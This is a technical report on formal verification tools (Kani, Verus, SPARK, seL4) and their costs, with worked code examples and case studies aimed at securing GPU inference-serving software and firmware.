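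Giving each tenant a whole GPU stops other tenants from probing its cache, reading its leftover data during a run or flipping bits in its memory. A tenant can still attack the host through the driver, since GPUBreach needs no second user. To stop this, the operator can put each tenant and its GPU in a separate virtual machine. The vulnerable driver then runs inside that virtual machine, and the IOMMU blocks the GPU from accessing memory outside it.

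Giving each tenant a dedicated GPU leaves hardware idle. If four tenants each keep a GPU busy a quarter of the time, they could ideally share one, but dedicated GPUs would mean buying four. A company serving its own model through an API can avoid that expense because its customers don't run code on the GPU. It can address its main risks for much less money with salted caches and a well-secured inference server.

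## Case studies of the Rust verifiers Kani and Verus

Memory-safe code can still give one page of the KV cache to two requests, leaking one customer's conversation into another's answer. The Rust verifiers Kani and Verus can rule out such mistakes before the program runs. Kani, developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), takes little more work than writing tests, but it covers a limited range of cases unless programmers add further annotations. Verus, developed by a group of universities and industrial laboratories, can prove much more. Its developers' five main case studies required between 3 and 13 lines of proof for each line of code.

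### An allocator with a missing check

The allocator below hands out fixed-size KV cache pages, which vLLM calls blocks. It keeps a list of free pages and a record of which request holds each page.

```rust
struct Pool {
    free: Vec<usize>,          // numbers of the free pages
    owner: Vec<Option<u64>>,   // the request that holds each page
}
impl Pool {
    fn alloc(&mut self, req: u64) -> Option<usize> {
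        let p = self.free.pop()?;      // None if no page is free
        self.owner[p] = Some(req);
        Some(p)
    }
    fn release(&mut self, req: u64, p: usize) {
        // missing: if self.owner[p] != Some(req) { return; }
        self.owner[p] = None;
        self.free.push(p);
    }
}
```

The property to prove is that `alloc` never returns a page that a request still holds. This version violates it. If a request releases page 3 twice, perhaps because its client disconnected just as the answer finished, page 3 appears twice in the free list and the next two requests both receive it. The Rust compiler accepts the program because it tracks ownership of memory but doesn't check what an integer represents.

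### Checking a small pool with Kani

A Kani user writes a proof harness, which resembles a unit test but has symbolic inputs instead of fixed ones:

```rust
#[kani::proof]
#[kani::unwind(7)]
fn one_request_per_page() {
    let mut pool = Pool::new(4);
    let mut held: [Option<u64>; 4] = [None; 4];
    for _ in 0..6 {
        let req: u64 = kani::any();
        if kani::any() {
            if let Some(p) = pool.alloc(req) {
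                assert!(held[p].is_none());
                held[p] = Some(req);
            }
        } else {
            let p: usize = kani::any();
            kani::assume(p < 4);
            pool.release(req, p);
            if held[p] == Some(req) { held[p] = None; }
        }
    }
}
```

Each `kani::any()` stands for every value of its type, so the harness covers any six calls to `alloc` or `release`, by any requests, on a pool of four pages. The array `held` independently records which request should hold each page. Each step has five possible operations (an allocation, or the release of one of four pages) and 2⁶⁴ possible request numbers, so six steps allow (5 × 2⁶⁴)⁶, or about 6 × 10¹¹⁹, sequences, far too many to test one by one.

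Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, describe how the tool covers them all at once:

1. Kani takes the Rust compiler's intermediate version of the program and translates it for CBMC, a bounded model checker originally built for C.
2. CBMC replaces each loop with copies of its body, up to the limit given by `unwind`, and adds a check that the loop has finished by then.
3. It turns the resulting program into one logical formula, which has a solution only if some input makes a check fail.
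4. A solver looks for a solution. If it finds one, Kani reports the failed check and can produce the input as an ordinary Rust test.

For the faulty allocator, one such input releases page 3 while it is already free and then calls `alloc` twice. With the missing line restored, no such input exists and the harness passes. By default, Kani also checks for integer overflow, division by zero, bad indices, dangling pointers and panics.

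A passing check covers only a pool of four pages and six calls. A 13-billion-parameter model on a 40 GB GPU leaves room for about 1,000 pages of 16 tokens each. Many allocator bugs would show up in a small pool, but an allocator that stored page numbers in 8 bits would work correctly until the pool grew past 256 pages.

The assumption `p < 4` also hides a panic in `release`, which a caller could trigger in production by passing a page number that doesn't exist. Kani would report the panic if the harness left the assumption out. A contradictory assumption is worse, because it excludes every input and makes any harness pass. Reviewers therefore have to read assumptions as carefully as code.

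Raising the limits soon becomes impractical. Delmas and colleagues tried to verify a greatest common divisor function from AWS's Firecracker. Its loop runs at most 93 times on 64-bit inputs, yet the check had not finished after an hour. They then gave Kani a loop invariant, a condition that holds before and after every pass. Kani only had to check that the condition holds at the start and that an arbitrary pass preserves it, which took 0.54 seconds. But the solver could not prove the obvious postcondition, that the result divides both inputs, so the published contract specifies only that the result is positive.

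### Proving every pool size with Verus

Verus is built around conditions of this kind. A precondition, marked `requires`, states what a function's callers must guarantee, and a postcondition, marked `ensures`, states what the function guarantees in return. For the allocator, the programmer also writes an invariant for the whole pool:

```rust
spec fn inv(&self) -> bool {
    &&& forall|i: int| 0 <= i < self.free.len() ==>
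            self.free[i] < self.owner.len()
            && self.owner[self.free[i] as int] is None
    &&& forall|i: int, j: int| 0 <= i < j < self.free.len() ==>
            self.free[i] != self.free[j]
}

fn alloc(&mut self, req: u64) -> (res: Option<usize>)
    requires old(self).inv(),
    ensures
        self.inv(),
        res is None ==> self.owner@ == old(self).owner@,
        res matches Some(p) ==> p < old(self).owner.len()
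            && old(self).owner@[p as int] is None
            && self.owner@ == old(self).owner@.update(p as int, Some(req)),
```

In words, every number in the free list refers to a real page that no request holds, and no number appears twice. Here `old(self)` is the pool before the call, and `@` treats a vector as a mathematical sequence. The proof goes by induction over the calls:

1. In a new pool, every page is in the free list once and has no owner, so the invariant holds.
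2. `alloc` removes a page p from the list. By the invariant, p had no owner and appeared only once, so the pages left in the list are still unowned.
3. `release` acts only if the request owns p. An owned page can't be in the free list, so adding p doesn't create a duplicate.

None of these steps depends on the size of the pool, so the proof covers every size. Without the ownership check in `release`, step 3 fails, because p may already be in the list.

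The last line of the postcondition, which requires that `alloc` change only the entry for p, is easy to forget. Without it, a faulty allocator could erase the record of a page that another request was using, put that page back in the free list and still satisfy the rest of the specification. `release` needs a similar condition.

To check a function, Verus turns its code and specification into formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver. When Z3 cannot complete a proof, the programmer adds hints, such as intermediate assertions or lemmas, but Z3 still produces most of the proof. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (Xie and Wang, 2026) describes a small program for which the programmer had to supply two sets of loop invariants and one assertion, while Z3's proof ran to 10,003 lines.

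Rust's ownership rules make the formulas much simpler. In a language without them, a verifier has to consider whether a write to `free` might also change `owner`, because two pointers may refer to the same memory. Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2024) measured the benefit in *Verus* by adding items to four linked lists in one function. Each item added about 1.6 milliseconds to Verus's checking time. The time rose sharply with Dafny, an older verifier that has to work out which pointers overlap.

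Compilation removes specifications, proofs and "ghost" variables (those used only in proofs), so the allocator runs as fast as the same Rust code without a proof.

Verus checks preconditions only where verified code calls the function. If a Python scheduler calls the allocator, run-time checks are needed where the two meet, for example to confirm that a page number exists. The specification is also too strict for vLLM, which deliberately lets requests share pages when their prompts begin with the same text. A realistic version would count the references to each page and state which tenants may share pages.

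### Kani at Amazon and beyond

Firecracker creates the lightweight virtual machines behind AWS Lambda and AWS Fargate, two services that run customers' code. In a blog post, the Kani project (2023) describes a seven-month collaboration between a scientist from its own team and a Firecracker engineer, which amounts to at most 14 person-months of work. They produced 27 harnesses, which took about 15 minutes to run on every code change, and found six bugs.

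Five of the bugs were in the rate limiter, which gives each virtual machine a budget of tokens for reading and writing data. The most significant was a rounding error. Suppose a token takes 1.5 nanoseconds to generate and 11 nanoseconds have passed. The limiter issues 7 tokens, which should use up 10.5 nanoseconds, but the code rounded this down to 10, so the customer could use half a nanosecond twice. The developers had written a proof by hand that this code was correct, but the proof also contained a rounding mistake.

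In some configurations the error let a customer exceed the limit by up to 0.01%. The sixth bug let a customer's virtual machine crash its own Firecracker process at start-up. These harms are modest relative to the effort, although the harnesses also help catch bugs in later changes. Delmas and colleagues report that Firecracker had 34 harnesses by 2026.

Kani's advantage over testing is clearest at awkward numerical boundaries. In s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of the QUIC network protocol, a function calculates how much data fits in a packet. A fuzzer, which runs a program on generated inputs, tried more than 16 million inputs in over ten minutes and found nothing, while Kani found a failing assertion in 20 seconds. The error occurred near the point where the length field grows from one byte to two.

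The best figures on how much work it takes to verify stronger properties come from Hifitime, a time-keeping library used in a Moon landing mission. It has 9,500 lines of code and 1,674 lines of harnesses, some drafted with an AI assistant. The work exposed six more bugs. One made the library miscalculate some long negative durations because the code subtracted where it should have added, and an existing test checked for the wrong answer. Delmas and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of these projects chose Kani themselves, so the projects may be unusually well suited to it.

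Rust's standard library is harder to verify. It contains about 34,000 functions, of which some 7,500 are unsafe and another 3,000 use unsafe code internally. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues) describes a public contest, launched in November 2024, that pays contributors for completed proofs. In the first 15 months, contributors wrote 725 Kani harnesses by hand. Progress then levelled off, so the organisers built a tool that generates harnesses automatically.

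| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Harnesses generated automatically | 16,748 |
| Of these, harnesses that passed | 11,970 |
| Functions verified against a written contract, by hand or automatically | 989 |
| Unsafe functions that passed without a contract | 622 |
| Functions skipped by the generator | 17,207 |

A pass from Kani needs interpretation. Programmers mark a function unsafe because its callers must follow some rule, yet Kani found no errors in the 622 unsafe functions even when it ignored all such rules. Either these functions are safe in every respect that Kani checks, or the danger is of a kind that Kani doesn't detect. Cook and colleagues treat them as candidates for human review.

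The campaign found no new memory-safety vulnerability. Cook and colleagues take this as a sign that the library's existing tests work well. However, the AI scanner at Microsoft's FORGE Lab found several memory errors in the same library. Some of those errors depended on code supplied by users, which usually reaches the library through generic functions. The harness generator skips generic functions, so the campaign provides little evidence about the safety of that part of the library.

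Kani can find errors of this general type when someone writes the right harness. The Kani project (2022) used it to reproduce a known out-of-bounds access in the Rust standard library's double-ended queue. For code with many pointers, the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* recommends a different kind of tool, such as VeriFast, which can reason about structures of any size. Contributors used VeriFast to verify 19 functions of the library's linked list.

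### Systems built with Verus

Lattuada and colleagues give line counts for five systems. The "trusted" lines are specifications and assumptions that people have to check by reading.

| System | Purpose | Code | Proof | Trusted | Proof per line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronKV | key-value store spread over several machines | 1,533 | 4,509 | 1,613 | 2.9 |
| Node replication | sharing a data structure among many threads | 736 | 5,237 | 369 | 7.1 |
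| NRKernel page table | mapping virtual to physical memory | 400 | 5,329 | 1,117 | 13.3 |
| Memory allocator | replacement for `malloc` | 3,178 | 13,703 | 282 | 4.3 |
| Persistent log | crash-safe storage | 739 | 2,913 | 1,284 | 3.9 |

The ratios are only a rough guide to effort, because one line of proof can take a minute or a day. Published work rarely reports person-time. One exception is the IronKV function that assigns ranges of keys to machines. Its first proof took about 300 lines and several days. The team later restated the problem in a restricted logic that the solver can handle automatically, which removed most of that work.

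The memory allocator is the case study most similar to the KV cache example. Its proof shows that every allocation returns memory that doesn't overlap any other live allocation, even when one thread frees memory that another thread allocated. Users need to read only 37 lines of specification to know what the allocator guarantees. Another 245 lines describe its assumptions about the operating system.

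The verified allocator is also much less complete than mimalloc, the C allocator on which it is based. It can't resize an allocation or provide more than 128 KiB at once, and it runs only 8 of mimalloc's 19 benchmarks. On those 8, it ranges from as fast as mimalloc to about 14 times slower. Proofs don't slow a program down, but the team had so far implemented and verified only some of mimalloc's optimisations. The persistent log was about as fast as an unverified equivalent, and its developers integrated it into a production storage system.

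Lattuada and colleagues cite early work on Atmosphere, a small operating-system kernel, that needed about 7.5 lines of proof per line of code. They also mention VeriSMo, a security module for confidential virtual machines. Anvil proves that controllers for Kubernetes, the cluster manager, avoid bad states and eventually reach the desired one.

*VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much specification a typical proof in these systems depends on. The average per function was 140 lines in IronKV, 730 in Atmosphere and 2,037 in one of Anvil's controllers. Engineers have to understand much of this specification before they can change a proof, so a verified system is harder to hand over to a new team than its code size suggests.

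Verus itself also changes quickly. Yang and colleagues left VeriSMo out of their benchmark because it uses a modified copy of a very old version of Verus. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *KVERUS* that the developers of CortenMM, the verified memory manager of the Asterinas operating system, had to adapt their proofs eight times in six months to keep up with new versions. An AI system wrote about a fifth of the proof code in that project, and people had to repair specifications that turned out to be wrong.

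These Verus projects don't report the flaws they found in a form that can be compared with Kani's results. A team that writes code and proof together fixes its mistakes before anyone counts them as bugs. The published results show that Verus can handle real systems code, but they don't show how much harm the proofs prevented.

### What the tools add to Rust, and what they trust

| Concern | Rust compiler | Kani | Verus |
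|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors in unsafe code | left to the programmer | finds most kinds | proves their absence for supported features, rejects the rest |
| Panics | allowed | finds them within the harness's limits | proves their absence for all permitted inputs |
| Integer overflow | wraps silently in optimised builds | finds it within the harness's limits | proves its absence |
| Rules such as "one request per page" | not checked | checks rules stated as assertions or contracts | proves detailed specifications, including protocols between machines |
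| Concurrent code | no data races in safe code | not supported | supported, with extra proof work |

Kani misses some errors in unsafe code, including violations of Rust's aliasing rules, which limit when two pointers may refer to the same memory. Delmas and colleagues recommend running Miri, an interpreter that detects such violations on concrete inputs, alongside Kani.

Both verifiers rely on their own translation of the program, on the solver and on the Rust compiler. A mistake in any of these could let a faulty program pass. No one has formally verified the Kani toolchain. Cook and colleagues trust it because of extensive testing and years of use.

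The larger risk for serving software is code that the verifier doesn't check. Kani lets a programmer replace a function with a simplified stand-in, as the Firecracker team did for the system clock, but it doesn't check that the stand-in behaves like the original. In Verus, a programmer can mark a function `external_body`, and the verifier assumes that the function meets its stated contract without checking the function's code. Every call to PyTorch or CUDA would need such a contract, and the proof of the surrounding Rust code would depend on that contract being correct.

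### Candidates in a serving stack

None of the systems in these case studies is an inference server or a GPU driver. Delmas and colleagues list network, time-keeping and operating-system software among the projects that use Kani, and the Verus systems in Yang and colleagues' benchmark cover a similar range. The closest systems are Firecracker and the formally verified hypervisor that *Nitro Isolation Engine* announces for AWS's Graviton5 instances, both in the virtualisation layer.

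Parsers are probably the best place to start with Kani. They are small, they take hostile input, and their errors tend to occur at numerical boundaries that fuzzers miss, as with llama.cpp's repeated overflows in GGUF size calculations. A Kani harness could check a Rust parser for model files, or for messages between the front end and the engine, on every possible header up to a fixed length.

To model a hostile customer, Firecracker's Kani harnesses put arbitrary values in the memory that Firecracker shares with the customer's virtual machine. A Rust GPU driver could use the same method for messages from the GPU, since GPUBreach showed that an attacker can forge them. Kani also suits per-tenant rate limits, because Firecracker's developers have already shown how to model the clock.

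The KV cache allocator is the strongest candidate for Verus. It is small, its main rule fits in a few lines, and a mistake can expose one tenant's data to another. But vLLM's allocator is written in Python, which neither tool can verify, so a team would first have to rewrite it in Rust and keep its interface stable. Until that rewrite is worthwhile, a Python assertion that a page has no owner before it is handed out would catch the same error at run time.

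Routers and web front ends are harder to verify with Kani, even when they are already written in Rust, because they consist largely of asynchronous code. Their developers can put the access and routing rules into ordinary functions and verify those separately. The scheduler code that chooses which request to run next is a poor target for either tool, because it changes often and a bad choice usually delays requests rather than exposing confidential data.

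## Nvidia's use of SPARK and its levels of proof

An operator can replace an inference server but not the firmware inside a GPU, so only the manufacturer can verify that layer. NVIDIA has verified parts of its firmware with SPARK, a subset of Ada, which is a programming language for critical systems such as aircraft and railways.

A SPARK programmer writes contracts for routines, using preconditions and postconditions like those in Verus. SPARK's verifier, GNATprove, uses automatic provers to check each contract and each operation that could fail at run time. Contracts can also run as ordinary checks, so a team can test a contract before trying to prove it.

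*Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder*, by Dross, Foliard and colleagues, defines five levels of assurance for SPARK code: Stone, Bronze, Silver, Gold and Platinum. Each level includes the guarantees of those below it. Dross, Foliard and their colleagues work for AdaCore, which develops and sells the SPARK tools, and for Thales and Altran, which use them.

### One routine at five levels

Suppose a firmware image begins with a header, and the header's first byte gives its length. This routine copies the header into a 64-byte buffer:

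```ada
type Byte is mod 256;
type Byte_Array is array (Positive range <>) of Byte;
subtype Buffer is Byte_Array (1 .. 64);

procedure Copy_Header (Image : Byte_Array; Header : out Buffer) is
   Length : constant Natural := Natural (Image (1));
begin
   for I in 1 .. Length loop
      Header (I) := Image (I);
   end loop;
end Copy_Header;
```

The routine meets the Stone level, which requires only that the code be valid SPARK. A C version would probably take two raw pointers, whereas SPARK arrays carry their bounds. Stone code can still contain serious errors, and this routine has several.

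Bronze covers initialisation and the flow of data. If the declared length is 20, the routine never fills the last 44 bytes of the buffer, which may still contain old data. GNATprove reports that `Header` might not be initialised, and the programmer fixes this by clearing the buffer first.

At Silver, GNATprove has to show that no run-time error can occur. It can't do so here, because a declared length of 200 would make the loop write 136 bytes past the end of the buffer. A short image with a large declared length would also make it read past the end of the image. The programmer has to compare the length with both arrays:

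```ada
procedure Copy_Header
  (Image : Byte_Array; Header : out Buffer; OK : out Boolean)
with
  Pre  => Image'First = 1 and Image'Last >= 1,
  Post => (if not OK then (for all B of Header => B = 0))
is
   Length : constant Natural := Natural (Image (1));
begin
   Header := (others => 0);
   OK := Length <= Header'Last and Length <= Image'Last;
   if OK then
      for I in 1 .. Length loop
         Header (I) := Image (I);
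      end loop;
   end if;
end Copy_Header;
```

The precondition requires callers to supply at least one byte, and GNATprove checks this at every call from SPARK code.

The postcondition, marked `Post`, takes the routine to Gold, the level for proofs of key properties. It requires that a rejected image leave the header empty, so that later code can't use part of a bad header. A version that copied the first 64 bytes of an overlong header before rejecting it would pass at Silver but fail at Gold.

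Platinum requires a complete specification:

```ada
Post =>
  OK = (Natural (Image (1)) <= 64
        and Natural (Image (1)) <= Image'Last)
  and then
    (for all I in Header'Range =>
       Header (I) =
         (if OK and I <= Natural (Image (1)) then Image (I) else 0))
```

This rules out mistakes such as writing `Image (1)` instead of `Image (I)` in the loop, which would fill the header with copies of one byte. To complete the proof, GNATprove also needs a loop invariant describing the buffer after each pass. The specification and invariant together are about as long as the code. The proof still doesn't show that the image is genuine, which requires a separate signature check.

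### Effort at Thales and Altran

Thales, a defence and electronics company, tried SPARK in 2016 on air-defence software already written in Ada. Dross and colleagues report the effort for each attempt:

| Code | Goal | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000-line application | Stone, then Bronze | 5 person-days | unfinished |
| numerical routine of under 10 lines | Gold | about ten times as long as setting up a test | Thales ruled out Gold for such code |
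| a few hundred lines that pack and unpack data | Silver | under half a person-day | reached |
| the same code | Gold, for one property | 2 person-days | removed a hidden weakness |
| 7,000 lines of a control program | Silver | under 1 person-day | reached |
| the same code | Gold, for safety properties | under 1 person-day to write contracts | proved automatically |

The effort per line needed to reach Silver varied more than tenfold, so no single rate is reliable for planning. Pointers were the main obstacle in the 300,000-line program. SPARK has supported a safe form of pointer since 2020, so a similar attempt might go better today. One of Thales's two studies also used 20 days of outside consulting, more than all the effort in the table combined.

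These figures exclude the work of porting code from C. In 2017 a Thales intern ported part of a cryptographic library from C to Ada and then to SPARK, and brought it to the Gold level. The six-month internship also included a second library, 90% of which GNATprove could prove automatically. Contracts replaced much of the defensive code, because GNATprove had shown that the errors this code guarded against could not occur.

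Altran's British branch, whose predecessors had developed SPARK since 1987, uses Silver as its default for both critical and less critical software. It considers Gold when a property is easy to prove but hard to test, such as a lift never moving with its doors open. It rarely attempts Platinum outside the most critical systems. On the SHOLIS project, it proved the most critical parts to Platinum and other parts only to Silver, and used data-flow contracts to show that the two groups could not interfere with each other.

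Altran's *Safe and Secure Software Using SPARK* (2017) gives figures for Tokeneer, an access-control system of about 10,000 lines funded by the US National Security Agency. Automatic provers handled 2,513 of its 2,623 proof obligations. Engineers proved another 43 with an interactive prover and settled the last 67 by review, so about one obligation for every 90 lines needed human work.

The same slides show an error that extensive testing had missed. The code multiplies a number by 10 to check whether the product fits its type, but the multiplication can overflow before the comparison. The programmer could avoid the overflow by dividing the limit by 10 instead. A Silver proof also covers operations inside such checks.

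### NVIDIA's conversion from C

In late 2018 NVIDIA's software security team tried SPARK on two C programs: a root of trust that other security processors on the chip rely on, and a program that resized protected memory regions. AdaCore's *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* reports that a small team converted nearly all of both programs within three months. The team concluded that better security and cheaper verification offset the costs of training and experimentation, but the case study gives no amounts.

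NVIDIA had five trained SPARK developers at the end of the trial and more than 50 by mid-2022. They used SPARK for the code that checks the authenticity and integrity of GPU firmware images, and for parts of the boot ROM, the secure monitor firmware and an isolation kernel. A boot ROM contains the first code a chip runs, and nobody can patch it after manufacture. An isolation kernel separates programs that share one small processor.

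Most teams used SPARK for new components, but Cameron Buschardt, an engineer on the isolation kernel, could compare his modules with equivalents in C. The machine code was almost identical, and he saw no difference in speed. His team had proved that the run-time checks could never fail, so they compiled the code without them. Safe Rust usually keeps such checks unless the compiler can show they are unnecessary.

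James Xu, who managed GPU software security, had expected development in SPARK to take twice as long as in C. He later called the actual effect "a minor annoyance", provided teams applied SPARK to small, well-isolated areas. AdaCore publishes no hours for comparable projects, so the extra time could be 5% or 40%. Buschardt recalled that his first attempts to prove non-trivial algorithms were "disastrous".

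AdaCore benefits from a flattering account, and a company that abandoned SPARK after a bad trial would be unlikely to appear in its marketing. NVIDIA also chose which components to convert, so the results may not apply to harder code. The best evidence in the case study is that NVIDIA kept expanding its use of SPARK for more than three years at its own expense. Its managers therefore probably found the cost acceptable, but the expansion doesn't show how many flaws the proofs prevented.

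Nvidia can also spread the cost of verification over an unusually large number of chips. According to *How to secure unique ecosystem shipping 1 billion+ cores?* (2025), the abstract of a talk at the hacking conference DEF CON, each of the company's chipsets contains 10 to 40 RISC-V control processors, and the company had shipped more than a billion of these processors by 2024. A billion processors correspond to 25 to 100 million chipsets, so a $5 million verification project would cost 5 to 20 cents per chipset.

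The total does not measure how much code has been proved. In *Proving Safety at Scale*, AdaCore's summary of the talk, Bristol describes proofs only for selected modules. In *Maximum Security Vision*, an NVIDIA blog post on cars, Sundaram likewise mentions Ada and SPARK only for "certain firmware elements".

### What NVIDIA's own attackers found

NVIDIA employs researchers to attack its products before outsiders do. In 2021, Adam Zabrocki and Alex Matrosov described an evaluation of firmware written in SPARK. Moy (2021) reports in *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* that they decompiled the firmware and found a weakness in the RISC-V specification. They then exploited it by glitching the chip, or briefly disturbing its operation so that it executes instructions incorrectly.

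The DEF CON talk *Glitching RISC-V chips: MTVEC corruption for hardening ISA* (2021) describes an attack on MTVEC, a register that holds the address to which the processor jumps when an error or interrupt occurs. GNATprove assumes that the processor handles such events correctly, so no SPARK proof could have ruled out the attack. Glitching usually requires physical access to the chip, which a cloud tenant doesn't have.

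Moy, who leads static analysis at AdaCore, wrote in a later post that the researchers had found no vulnerabilities in the firmware's code. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one piece of firmware, and the researchers worked for its manufacturer.

A year later the team reviewed 17 projects it had evaluated since 2020 and compared three in SPARK with six in C or C++. Moy reports in *When Formal Verification with SPARK is the Strongest Link* that Zabrocki called the difference "huge". The team found fewer security bugs in the SPARK projects, and those it found were in the design or in how software and hardware interact. The researchers could look for these deeper bugs because they didn't have to spend time on simple memory errors.

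Moy's post gives no bug counts. If all three SPARK projects had fewer bugs than any of the six others, chance alone would produce that result only once in 84 times, because nine projects can be split into groups of three and six in 84 ways. Selection is the more serious problem, because NVIDIA chose small, isolated components for SPARK, and small components tend to have fewer bugs in any language. A fair comparison would need bugs per line and roughly equal effort by the attackers.

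The attackers' own account, *Exploitation in the era of formal verification* (Tereshkin and Zabrocki, 2022), is less favorable to SPARK than AdaCore's posts. According to its abstract, the paper covers real vulnerabilities in formally proven software and an exploit for one of them. NVIDIA's proved code has therefore contained flaws that an attacker could use.

The header routine shows how a hardware interface can invalidate a proof. The routine reads the image's first byte twice, once to set `Length` and again when it copies the header. If another processor can change the image in memory, the first read could return 20 and the second 200. The routine would then copy only 20 bytes, but the copied header would give its length as 200, and later C code that relied on that length could read past the 64-byte buffer.

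GNATprove would accept the routine even at Platinum, because it assumes that an ordinary input stays the same during a call. To prevent the attack, the programmer could first copy the whole image into private memory. SPARK also lets programmers mark data as able to change unexpectedly, but they have to know which data to mark.

GNATprove also doesn't detect memory exhaustion, as Zabrocki pointed out in 2021. AdaCore's separate tool, GNATstack, can find some cases. The proof doesn't cover timing requirements or bits flipped by cosmic rays either.

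### Where proved code meets C

SPARK code can call C, so NVIDIA did not have to convert a whole program at once. Marko Mitic, who spoke with Zabrocki in 2025, explained that when SPARK code calls a C function, GNATprove proves that the function's precondition holds, but the team has to test the postcondition because nothing guarantees what the C code does. InfoconDB's *Marko Mitic* describes him as leading the adoption of Ada and SPARK, so he is not neutral about their benefits, but this limit applies to any SPARK program that calls C.

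As with Verus, the verifier doesn't check calls from unverified code. If C code passes `Copy_Header` an empty image or the wrong length, and the run-time checks have been removed, the same memory corruption could occur as before. The function that C calls should therefore validate its input. It still has to rely on the C caller for the size of the memory the pointer refers to, because it can't determine that from an address. C code that shares memory with SPARK code can also overwrite the SPARK code's data, as it can with Rust.

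A proof can also rest on assumptions that programmers have added by hand. In SPARK, a line beginning with `pragma Assume` makes GNATprove accept a statement without proof, and other annotations dismiss a warning or skip a routine. NVIDIA's *Unit Verification*, part of a published process for car software, sets out how the company controls these exceptions:

1. Engineers delete old results and run GNATprove again. Any remaining warning, error or unproved check fails the code.
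2. Reviewers search for every assumption and dismissed warning, and each one needs a convincing written justification.
3. Reviewers also examine every routine that engineers have excluded from proof. Another static analysis tool, CodePeer, checks the unproved Ada code.
4. GNATstack measures how much stack memory each routine uses. Any routine that uses more than five times the median needs a limit in the design documents.

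Because engineers have to follow these rules, they are better evidence of what verification involves than AdaCore's testimonials. They also show that a successful GNATprove run is only part of the work. According to Business Wire, NVIDIA used Ada and SPARK for some of the most critical parts of its Drive OS car software. The process was designed for ISO 26262, a car-safety standard, so firmware for server GPUs may follow different rules.

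### Silver and small components

Of the five levels, Silver probably offers the most benefit for the effort for low-level code in C. Engineers don't have to specify its goal separately, because the language already defines what counts as a run-time error. They still have to write some preconditions, but they can't forget to forbid buffer overflows. In Thales's data-packing code, proving one additional property took at least four times as long as reaching Silver. Gold is worth that effort only for a property whose failure would be very damaging, such as the firmware loader rejecting unsigned images.

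Compared with safe Rust, Silver mainly adds protection against crashes. If a Rust web front end crashes on an out-of-bounds index, the operator can restart it and install a patch, but a chip whose boot ROM crashes the same way may never start, and the manufacturer can't fix it.

Proof at the Silver level can miss some arithmetic mistakes. Ada's modular integers wrap around by definition, so a program can calculate a wrong size without a run-time error. GNATprove would still reject the code if the wrong size could lead to an access outside an array.

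Small components suit this method because they have few connections to unproved code. If a 2,000-line image checker calls five C functions, reviewers can examine all five contracts closely. A large driver might call hundreds of operating-system functions, each with undocumented rules about locks and memory, and one wrong contract could undermine the proof. Small firmware components also tend to change less often than a driver or scheduler, so their proofs need less repair.

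Within the serving stack, the best candidates for proof are boot code, signature checks, isolation kernels and the code that parses messages between the GPU and its driver. The driver overflow in GPUBreach came from the same kind of mistake as in the first version of `Copy_Header`. NVIDIA would have to do most of this work. Operators can ask NVIDIA which components it has proved, to what level and under which assumptions, and then focus their own testing on the rest.

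A team starting a new component may prefer Rust with Verus, especially if its engineers already know Rust. AdaCore itself will work on Verus with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, according to *AdaCore and CMU Researchers Announce Collaboration around Formal Verification of Rust* (Barker, 2026). AdaCore is also trying to lower the cost of SPARK with GNAT Foundry, which combines AI-written code with SPARK proofs, according to the company's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*.

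## The cost record of seL4 and other full proofs

The developers of seL4 have published an unusually detailed record of the cost of a full functional proof like those at SPARK's Platinum level. seL4 is a microkernel, so only the most basic operating system functions, such as switching between threads and passing messages, run in the processor's privileged mode. Drivers, file systems and networking run as ordinary programs.

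### The chain of proofs

The seL4 proofs connect four descriptions of the same kernel. The choice of which thread to run next shows how they differ:

1. The abstract specification lets the kernel pick any runnable thread, or the idle thread.
2. The executable specification gives a definite method. It searches a set of queues in order of priority and gives threads of equal priority turns.
3. The C code carries out this method with arrays and pointers.
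4. The binary is the machine code that the GCC compiler produces from the C.

The developers proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that it allows only behavior the higher one also allows. For the C code, they defined a relation R between a state s of the C program and a state σ of the executable specification. The proof must show that whenever R(s, σ) holds and the C code can move from s to s′, the specification can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds. Once this is proved for every kind of step, the result extends by induction to runs of any length. The model lets user programs do anything, so the result also holds for malicious ones.

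For the last link, a separate set of tools checks that GCC's output has the meaning the proof assigned to the C code. This check would fail if GCC miscompiled the kernel, so GCC is not part of the trusted computing base.

The isolation proofs show that, under the abstract specification, a program can't change data without authorisation (integrity), take resources away from others (availability) or learn their data (confidentiality). Refinement carries these results down to the binary, but they depend on how an engineer configures the system. According to the seL4 project, integrity requires that isolated components have no write access to each other. Confidentiality holds between the domains of a special scheduler, not between arbitrary threads. Some processor types also lack some of the proofs; the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm was still unfinished in March 2026.

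According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, developers found defects in the unverified multicore and Intel virtualisation configurations, and minor ones in the boot code and in assumptions about hardware and compilers. The project has an interest in this result, and multicore code is inherently harder to get right. But because both kinds of code come from the same project, the contrast is more informative than a comparison with an unrelated kernel.

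### What the proofs assume

The original seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof left out about 1,200 lines of C that start up the machine, according to a 2010 paper by Heiser and others. It also left out the assembly code, which saves registers and switches between threads. That leaves 7,500 verified lines of C, although later accounts give the figure as 8,500.

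The proofs also depend on the hardware. The processor model in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) omits time and caches, including the cache that stores recent page-table entries. If the kernel withdrew a program's access to a page but failed to clear the cached entry, the program could keep using the page, and the proof would not expose the mistake.

### Sorting out the cost figures

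People quote several figures for the effort behind seL4, and each measures something different.

| Figure | What it includes |
|---|---|
| about 25 person-years | design, documentation, code, proof, research and tools |
| about 20 person-years | the proof, with 9 person-years of reusable tools and libraries |
| 11 person-years | the proof of seL4 alone |
| about 2.5 person-years | the abstract specification, a prototype in the language Haskell, and the C code |
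| 6 person-years | the team's estimate for proving a similar kernel with the same methods |

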